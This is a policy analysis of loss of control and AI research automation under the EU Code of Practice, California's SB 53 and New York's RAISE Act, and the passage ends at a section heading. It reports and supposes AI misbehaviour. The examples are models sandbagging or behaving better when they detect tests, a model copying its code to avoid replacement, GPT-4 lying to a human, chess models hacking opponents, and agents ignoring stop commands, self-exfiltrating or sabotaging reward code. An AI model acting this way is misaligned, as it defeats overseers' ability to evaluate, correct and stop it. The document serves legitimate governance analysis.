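# Loss of control and AI research automation in the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

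## Which rules are these, and what are loss of control and research automation?

Three sets of rules cover how developers of the most advanced AI models should deal with loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) in July 2025 as a guide to the European Union's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law that September. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) became law in December but takes effect on 1 January 2027.

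Around the same time, AI systems began to do a noticeable part of the work of AI research. Developers expect that part to grow, and some warn that this could make it harder to keep control of AI systems. The three texts treat this prospect unevenly, and much depends on the safety framework that each developer writes for itself.

### A voluntary code for binding duties

The AI Act is binding law across the EU. Its Article 55 applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the companies behind the most capable models on the European market. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, lists the article's four duties: evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models digitally and physically secure. The article does not specify how a company should do any of this or what level of risk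 is too high.

The Code fills that gap. The Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants took part (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with loss of control, which is one of four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess. The others are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

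Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than it would otherwise have. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 55 of the Act applies either way, so it binds both Google, which signed, and Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not.

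In September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had still not signed, nor had large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It is less clear what the signatures of some smaller companies cover, because a provider that has no systemic-risk model and plans none can choose whether to commit to the safety chapter.

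The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In their statement at the start of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to raise it, consider criteria other than computing power, or make it easier for providers to contest the presumption.

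The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). According to Hill, models already on the market when the duties began get a further year. By November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). That month the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, briefed the Act's advisory forum on recent technical developments, including the automation of AI research.

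### Two state laws with nearly the same text

California binds developers directly by statute, without a code of practice. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU presumption but outside the California law. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

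A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train one of the largest models in the world without having to publish a safety framework. The legislators acknowledge in their findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

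New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole of the earlier article and replaced it with a text that follows California's word for word for long stretches. It uses the same 10^26 and $500 million tests as California's. The law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it and have the power to make rules.

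California's findings list loss of control, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the concerns behind the law. The matching sentence in New York's findings refers only to "catastrophic risks". Both laws include "loss of control" in their lists of incidents that developers must report, but neither defines it.

Congress could still override both state laws. *AI+ Government* (Axios, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a bipartisan group of House members released a discussion draft that would, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models. Federal law would instead require large frontier developers to plan for risks and report critical incidents.

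### What the terms mean

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It does not require that anyone has been harmed or that the loss is permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, surveyed the literature and found no agreed meaning of the term. The International AI Safety Report, a consensus document by a large group of experts, uses a much more demanding definition, which covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

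Stix and colleagues propose sorting such cases by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A coding agent that ignores its instructions until its operator switches it off an hour later is a deviation at most on this scale, but it is already loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal wording. A statute that uses the phrase without defining it leaves developers to work out which of these the legislature meant.

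Research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development with little or no human involvement. The systems write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. One possible result is self-improvement, in which a model raises its own capabilities or those of its successors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. It says no system can do this yet.

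Automated AI research can also have aims other than building a more capable model. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

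Research automation and self-improvement are both distinct from loss of control. Suppose a company runs two agents. One automates part of AI research by running training experiments overnight. It remains under full control because it logs every step, a scientist reads the results in the morning, and anyone on the team can stop it. The other pays invoices and has never done any research, but when its operators withdraw its access, it evades their control by carrying on through a second account that it had opened without their knowledge.

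### Why people connect them

The usual argument for a connection is that people may be unable to check everything a model writes. Engineers who write the code for a new model know roughly what is in it. If a model writes the code, they know only what they review, and there can soon be more than they can read. At Anthropic, the typical engineer already merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. The company now has Claude review proposed changes before they are merged. It estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and missed the other two thirds.

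With this step the model takes over part of the checking as well as part of the building. If it has a flaw, such as a tendency to conceal its mistakes, it may pass the flaw on to the successor it helps to build, and fewer people are in a position to notice. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay for Anthropic, describe a similar bad outcome, in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood, until people lose control. They do not present this as a forecast. Models might equally turn out to be aligned well enough to solve problems that people have failed to solve, and Favaro and Clark are less certain about this question than about any other in the essay.

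The pace of AI progress is a further worry. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that faster progress creates new dangers, and called on companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted the same weekend, argues for continuing with care because an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, and could help to align models and build defences against dangerous ones. This is a fair point, but somebody still has to check that the safety research is sound, and if models do that too, their checks will also need checking.

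How much research AI now does depends on what one counts. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code is only part of research, and in September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as a whole (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced scientist days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

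OpenAI published further measurements on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

Recent models did less well in an outside test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked them to invent a training technique as good as one from a new paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test used only one technique, so it is weak evidence about invention in general. But the result is consistent with Anthropic's own account that Claude carries out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person and is much weaker at choosing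 which problem to work on.

### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

A safety framework is a developer's own document about severe risks. It lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, the thresholds at which it will take further measures, and the measures themselves, such as tighter security or a delayed release. Anthropic published an early one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had their own. These frameworks were promises that a company could rewrite at any time, and it risked little beyond its reputation by breaking them.

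In nearly identical findings, the California and New York legislatures observe that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers give consistent and sufficient information, so disclosure has to be mandatory. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework", and the RAISE Act requires the same from January 2027. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, mitigations, use of outside assessors, response to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. A state can now use civil penalties to enforce what used to be a promise to the public. A developer may still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

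The Code commits its signatories to the same practice. Each must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework with measurable tiers of risk and a description of the safeguards required at each tier. Under the safety chapter, signatories must also estimate, for each risk with such tiers, when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached so far. The state laws do not require this estimate. The signatory must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and notify the AI Office of it. The public sees less than in the United States because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions, which CSET regrets. CSET also notes that signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they must set their criteria in advance and so cannot quietly loosen them when a release is due.

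## What does the EU Code of Practice say about self-improvement and research automation?

The Code lists self-improvement and research automation among the things that might lead to a loss of control. Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess the risk of losing control of its model. Signatories do not have to assess research automation as a separate risk, and the Code does not define when a model counts as having automated research.

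The AI Act, on which the Code rests, is vaguer still. Its definition of systemic risk mentions neither control nor how companies build models. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale among the businesses and people who use the model.

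The recitals, which explain an EU law's purpose without imposing duties, come closer. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists concerns that "international approaches have so far identified". One is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Another, several items later, is the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". So the legislators were considering models that train other models by 2024, when the Act came into force. They didn't mention models that improve themselves or explain what harm they expected from models that train others. They also listed this concern separately from the one about control, whereas the Code's drafters combined the two.

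### A cause on one list, a risk on the other

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's safety chapter from the Future of Life Institute, lists possible sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3. They include 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight and automating AI research and development. One capability covers self-replicating, self-improving and modifying the model's "own implementation environment". The appendix also lists tendencies, such as misalignment with human intent or colluding with other models, and circumstances, such as how much computing power a model can use and how closely people oversee it.

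Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control, one of the four specified systemic risks, and states that it "may emerge" from misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, or "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

A signatory cannot drop loss of control from its assessment, however unlikely it thinks the risk is. It must write scenarios, run tests, estimate the risk and define measurable risk tiers. It considers research automation only when working out how loss of control might arise. If it can justify concluding that its model's research skills add little to that risk, it need not set a threshold for them.

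On a strict reading, though, a signatory that analyses where its risks come from must consider all 14 capabilities listed in Appendix 1.3, one of which is research automation. The list begins with "Model capabilities include", and under the glossary, "including" and its variants introduce "the minimum required by the term".

Research automation could also do harm while people stay fully in control. A company whose models obey every instruction and carry out AI research many times faster than its rivals can might gain a dangerous amount of economic or political power. None of the four specified risks covers this. Appendix 1.1 mentions "concentration of power" among the examples that signatories draw on when they look for further systemic risks, but the company decides whether its own growing power is a systemic risk.

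### What the words cover

The glossary has no entry for self-improvement, self-replication or research automation. It does define deception, as model behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. This includes a model detecting a test and underperforming on it.

The gap matters most for modest cases. If a model proposes a better setting for training its own next version, and an engineer tries it and keeps it, that might be self-improvement or ordinary engineering with a good assistant. Research automation is similarly unclear. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. That could count as "capabilities to automate AI research and development", since the phrase sets no minimum share, but Appendix 1.4 uses the word "autonomously", which seems to require more.

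In another respect Appendix 1.4 is very broad, because the glossary extends the term "AI model" to models that pose no systemic risk. A model that trains a small spam filter with no human help has therefore "autonomously" created an AI model, though few people would see this as a step towards losing control.

The drafters expected such doubts. Signatories agree to interpret the Code by its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith by looking at the probability and severity of harm. This settles the case of the spam filter, but it is less helpful for an agent that designs half of the experiments for the company's next flagship model, because people who accept the same purpose can disagree about how dangerous that is. The signatory judges first, and the AI Office may later disagree.

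The definition of loss of control has also drawn criticism. Stix and colleagues, whose survey found no agreed meaning of the term, argued that policymakers need a common one. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a later post by their organisation, Apollo Research, on how to test models under the Code, describes loss of control as an outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Code requires neither condition.

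If an agent ignores a stop command and keeps running for forty minutes until an engineer cuts off its access, the episode fits the Code's definition but not Apollo's. An evaluator who uses Apollo's narrower definition could omit such episodes from a report that the Code requires to cover them.

There is a good case for the broader wording. The definition only determines what a company must examine, and the company considers severity later, when it estimates the harm. Small failures also provide most of the available evidence about large ones. But no current agent follows every instruction every time, and the Code doesn't define "reliably", so the definition could cover almost any model. Much then depends on how well the company does the rest of the assessment.

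### One model, step by step

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that can run training experiments unaided, given a research question and a budget of computing power. The company must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market, in addition to lighter tests during development.

The company begins by identifying risks (Measure 2.1). Loss of control is already on the list. To find others, it considers what it knows about this model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. It also considers the nature of each risk, such as whether it could happen faster than people can respond, set off other risks or be hard to reverse. Speed is clearly relevant for a model that runs dozens of experiments overnight. The Code's recitals add that signatories should take account of where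 research and development is heading, so a company whose model can almost run experiments alone has reason to consider that ability too.

Next the company writes scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2). In one, a model improving a coding assistant could add training examples that make the new assistant less likely to report its own mistakes. In another, the model could start extra runs on machines that nobody assigned to it, and these could carry on after engineers stop the original experiment. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, but it does not prescribe either of these. The choice of scenarios is probably the most important one in the process for research automation, because the later risk modelling must build on them. If a company writes none about research automation, it has little reason to test for it.

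The company then gathers information from sources other than its own model (Measure 3.1), such as incident databases, interviews with experts and forecasts of how efficient algorithms will become. It uses this information to help design its evaluations (Measure 3.2), which must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The evaluations cover what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and permissions allow, and what effects it has.

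For the model in the example, one test could measure research automation by recording how much of a training project the model completes alone. Another could check whether the model stays within the limits people set, by giving it a chance to exceed its computing budget, apparently unnoticed. A high score for research automation is therefore weak evidence about loss of control until the company combines it with evidence about the model's behaviour.

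Tests of behaviour are also less developed than tests of capability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that benchmarks of general capability were relatively mature, while safety benchmarks were still under active development. Many safety benchmarks covered only narrow aspects of safety, and many used questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren recommended adding red-teaming, in which human experts try to provoke harmful behaviour.

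The Code requires evaluators to have relevant expertise, enough computing power and enough time, and says at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searches early and fails to find qualified ones. The company can also skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and must show no more than minor increases on lightweight benchmarks of its general and risk-specific abilities. A model that can run its own experiments when the earlier one could not should fail this test, provided the company wrote a risk scenario about such experiments or measured the ability.

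Once it has the results, the company traces the paths by which the model could cause harm (Measure 3.3). In the coding assistant scenario, the doctored data goes into training, the new assistant passes its tests, and customers install it and trust its reports. The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a number, a single word such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Two companies with the same test results could legitimately choose different words, and there is no common scale for comparing them. Each company judges its estimate against risk tiers it has defined itself.

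The company continues to monitor the model after release, including in its own products (Measure 3.5). It gives a number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They also get a version with the fewest safety measures and, where it exists, the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers). This could matter a good deal for research automation, since customers and outside researchers will try the model on experiments the company never thought of. If they find that it can do much more than the original assessment supposed, the company may have to revise its report to the AI Office.

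### Tests that a model can recognise

All these steps rely on test results, which can understate what a model can do. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Under-elicitation means that testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, perhaps because they gave it poor tools. Deception includes "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly. The Code suggests giving the model more computing time, better tools and different prompts, and fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. Testers must also give the model tools like those it will have in actual use. For example, testing the experiment-running model on a single processor wouldn't show whether it can manage a cluster.

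In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research found evidence that this duty is hard to fulfil. Its researchers edited the written reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model. Removing passages in which the model reasoned about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on signs that it was in a test, so an evaluator who relied on the original results would have underestimated how often it acts covertly.

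Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and found unstated awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need to see a model's internal activations, fine-tune the model, and use any tools the developer has for suppressing its awareness of tests. It suggests official guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access under the Code. Apollo evaluates models for the major developers, so it stands to benefit from better access. But its argument holds up, because nobody could have run the o3 experiment without permission to edit the model's reasoning.

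The Code already lists activations and chains of thought among the things that an evaluation team may need, and it applies the same standard of access to outside evaluators. However, the access need only be "adequate", and the more intrusive kinds are required only "as appropriate", so a company that offers less access can argue that it was enough.

### Why models count as insiders

The Code's security rules treat a model as a possible attacker as well as a target for theft. The glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to the organisation's sensitive resources. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and "model self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

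The drafters don't explain why they included models, but research automation suggests a reason. An agent that runs training experiments needs permission to read the company's code, use its data and start jobs on its computers. An employee with the same permissions could leak the company's most valuable asset or secretly sabotage its next product. So could a model, and many copies of it may be working at once.

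Appendix 4.4 gives signatories four objectives against insider threats and lists a measure for each. Two of the measures, background checks and training staff to recognise and report threats, suit only people. The other two, which suit models, require signatories to put models in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what they can reach) and to check training data for signs of tampering.

These measures are somewhat awkward for a model that does AI research, because a model in a tight sandbox can't do its job of starting training runs on the company's main cluster. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the change to the AI Office. The signatory could, for example, make the model submit every job through a gateway that caps computing power and blocks weight transfers.

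A model that writes training code could also get around checks on training data by altering the program that scores the new model's answers, so that training rewards the wrong behaviour. The Code's objective of reducing the risk of sabotage to training and use is broad enough to cover this, but the listed measure would not detect it. The Code also requires companies to test their defences against insiders, but the only method it names is "periodic personnel integrity testing", which was clearly designed for people.

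A model is exempt from the security rules if at least one model that anyone can download is more capable. This exemption makes more sense for theft than for sabotage. Few people would steal a model when they could download a better one for free, but a weaker model could still damage the training of a stronger one. The exemption covers only the weaker model, so the company must still protect the stronger one against every kind of insider, including other models, unless it is also exempt.

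### What the AI Office has added since

Signatories agreed to read the Code together with any guidance from the AI Office, so the Office could clarify what research automation means without rewriting the text. The chairs who led the drafting asked for such guidance as technology develops. They also asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. They warned that following the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the Office, and urged it to set up a unit for this.

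DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's guide, lists five sets of Commission guidelines up to July 2026, one of them still a draft, and none is about loss of control. More detailed interpretation of other parts of the Code has begun to appear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of each measure, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist. A similar study of Appendix 1.3 could clarify how much of the research a model must do, and with how little supervision, before a signatory has to treat it as a source of risk.

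On loss of control itself, the Commission has mainly paid for technical help. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that it invited bids in May 2025 for work on assessing systemic risks. The contracts were worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and one lot was for loss of control. Under the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors must hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds". They must also build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use, write a standard procedure for risk assessment, and brief the Office on new models and incidents.

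The Commission awarded contracts in late 2025. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) lists METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, among the organisations working for it. METR confirms that it advises the AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control, and that the contract is a small part of its income. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes other research that combines autonomous capabilities with AI research automation to better predict which capabilities could lead to loss of control. METR's advice is therefore likely to cover research automation, though the tender notice doesn't mention it.

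The contractors started from a slightly different idea of loss of control. Procurement records quoted in The Irish Times describe it as something that "may result in large-scale safety or security threats", and Vanschoren used nearly the same phrase to summarise the draft of the Code current in spring 2025. The Code's final definition has no such phrase. If the contractors' thresholds follow the older wording, they may cover only large threats, while signatories must also consider smaller failures of control.

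The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced an article by the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre on the related problem of how evaluations can provide useful information about risks without overburdening companies.

The Office started asking companies about their practice once its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the Code's chairs had recommended, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

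The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are more directly about control. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Code's examples of changes that a company should describe in its Model Report already include a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read.

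A company's answers are still self-reported. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. To do this for a model that can run its own training experiments, the AI Office would need to repeat the company's tests or run better ones, and it could use the private evaluation tools it has commissioned.

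## When does a model evade control under California and New York law?

Under both state laws, a model evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Neither law defines "evading" or "control", and neither uses the term "self-improvement" or "research automation". The EU Code is broader because its definition of loss of control does not require harm.

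Most duties under the two laws depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer can usually leave a danger that falls outside that definition out of both its framework and its summaries to the state.

### The elements of catastrophic risk

The statutes, as AGORA and the New York State Senate reproduce them, both define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two harms. These are death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

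- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons clause)
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision (the crime clause)
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user" (the evasion clause)

The definition concerns a risk, so it can apply before anything has gone wrong. Neither law specifies how likely the harm must be. In ordinary legal use, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, and a risk is material if it is significant enough to matter to a decision. The legal publication Lawfare, in its summary of SB 53, paraphrases "material" as "physical", which has a different meaning.

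The original RAISE Act set a stricter test, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance that its model will disable a hospital network and kill 100 patients. Those deaths are foreseeable and most people would call the risk material, but the deaths aren't probable.

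The developer's activity does not have to be the only cause of the harm. If an agent turns off a chemical plant's alarm and a worn valve then fails, leading to an explosion, the agent has contributed to the explosion without causing it alone. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the RAISE Act as covering harm "caused or materially enabled" by the developer's conduct, but the statute requires only a material contribution, which seems easier to show.

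The harm must exceed 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Property can be "tangible or intangible", so it plausibly includes data, money in a bank account and trade secrets. Both laws exclude a loss in the value of equity. If an agent wipes a bank's records and the bank's shares then lose $30 billion in value, the loss of the records may count toward the $1 billion, but the fall in the share price does not.

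Lost business is harder to classify. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered damage to "rights in money or property", but the final text refers only to property. If a factory stands idle for a month, its lost revenue is arguably not a loss of property.

The legislature also narrowed the single-incident requirement. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft, quotes a version that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law keeps only "single incident". A court would probably infer that a long series of separate harms no longer counts. It is less clear whether a court would treat an agent's spread through thousands of companies' networks over three weeks as one incident or thousands.

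Another change is that the final text requires the incident to involve a model actually evading control. The July draft referred to incidents involving a "dangerous capability", which included the capacity to evade control. Developers still have to assess the risk in advance, but a model that could evade control is not a catastrophic risk under this clause if it almost certainly never would.

### What counts as evading

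On a narrow reading, a model evades control only if it gets around something meant to restrain it, for example by disabling a monitor, using a password nobody gave it, or copying itself out of its developer's reach. On a broad reading, it evades control whenever it acts in a way that people can't direct or stop, even by mistake.

Suppose an agent that runs a city's water treatment misreads a sensor, adds too much of a chemical and poisons 200 people before anyone notices. The broad reading covers this because nobody was in control of the dosing, but the narrow reading doesn't because the agent never got around any restraint.

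Several things favour the narrow reading. "Evading" ordinarily suggests active avoidance, and we wouldn't usually say that a car with failed brakes had evaded its driver. Both laws also use "loss of control" in their definitions of critical safety incidents, and courts tend to assume that different phrases in a law have different meanings. The July draft of SB 53 told developers to describe how they test for risks from malfunctions, misuse and models evading control, which suggests that evasion is distinct from malfunction.

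The best evidence for the broad reading is in California's findings, which attribute three dangers (hacking, biological attacks and loss of control) to "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The crime clause covers hacking and the weapons clause covers biological attacks, which leaves the evasion clause to cover loss of control.

Some commentators read the clause this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and the online commentary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* both summarise it simply as "loss of control". Under SB 53, courts must also construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes.

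New York's law has no such instruction, and its findings don't mention loss of control. The same words could therefore have a wider meaning in California than in New York. But a New York court might well follow California's interpretation, because New York's legislators copied so much of the text.

The committee's two analyses give examples of models with "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight". In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and claimed to have impaired vision when asked whether it was a bot. In another, a model due to be replaced inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version. Models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack the opposing program. Only the model that moved its code was clearly resisting its developer's control, since GPT-4 deceived a stranger and the chess models cheated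 at a game.

If legislators had all these cases in mind, "evading" covers a wide range of behavior, but every example involves a model getting around some obstacle. None is a simple mistake like the one at the water plant. The narrow reading therefore seems somewhat stronger given the text and its history, but a developer that relied on it would be taking a risk in California.

Even on the narrow reading, a model can evade control without deceiving anyone. Both laws separately define an incident in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls, but the evasion clause does not require deception. An agent that announces it will ignore a stop command, and then does so, could still be evading control.

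It is also unclear whether the model must intend to escape. The crime clause avoids this problem because it depends on what crime a human would have committed by doing the same thing. The evasion clause has no such test, so a court would probably look at the model's behaviour and ask whether there was a restraint and whether the model got past it.

Neither law expressly says that the evasion must cause the harm. Both require the harm to arise from an incident that involves the evasion. If an agent switches off its activity log and an unrelated programming error in the same job then destroys a factory, the developer could reasonably argue that the evasion made no difference.

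### Whose control

Control could mean only that people can stop or correct a model, or it could also require the model to follow their instructions. An agent that ignores an instruction but stops when someone presses a stop button has evaded control only in the second sense.

California considered a more concrete test based on whether developers can shut down their models. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them to be able to do so. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed that SB 53 at least require developers to disclose whether they could. The final law contains neither requirement.

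The statutes' clause refers to the control of the "frontier developer or user", which suggests that evading the control of either is enough. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shortens the phrase to "evading developer control", and Lawfare's summary also omits the user. Under that shorter version, the clause would not cover an agent that defied its user as long as the developer could still switch it off.

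Whether a model has evaded control is harder to decide when the developer and the user want different things. Suppose a customer tells an agent to turn off the developer's monitoring, and the agent obeys. It is evading the developer's control but is still under the customer's. Now suppose a hospital uses a model to manage its oxygen supply, and the developer releases a safety update that makes the model reject manual commands. A nurse tries to override the model and fails, and 60 patients are seriously injured. The model has escaped the hospital's control, even though it is working as its developer designed it to.

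Read literally, the clause covers both cases. A narrower reading would depend on who had the final say over the model, but neither law gives the developer or the user priority. Neither law defines "user" either. In the hospital, the user could be the nurse, the hospital or a software company that built the oxygen system on top of the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't shut down other people's copies. It would be odd to say that those copies evade the developer's control, since the developer gave up that control on purpose. They can probably evade only their users' control.

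### Serious crime without oversight

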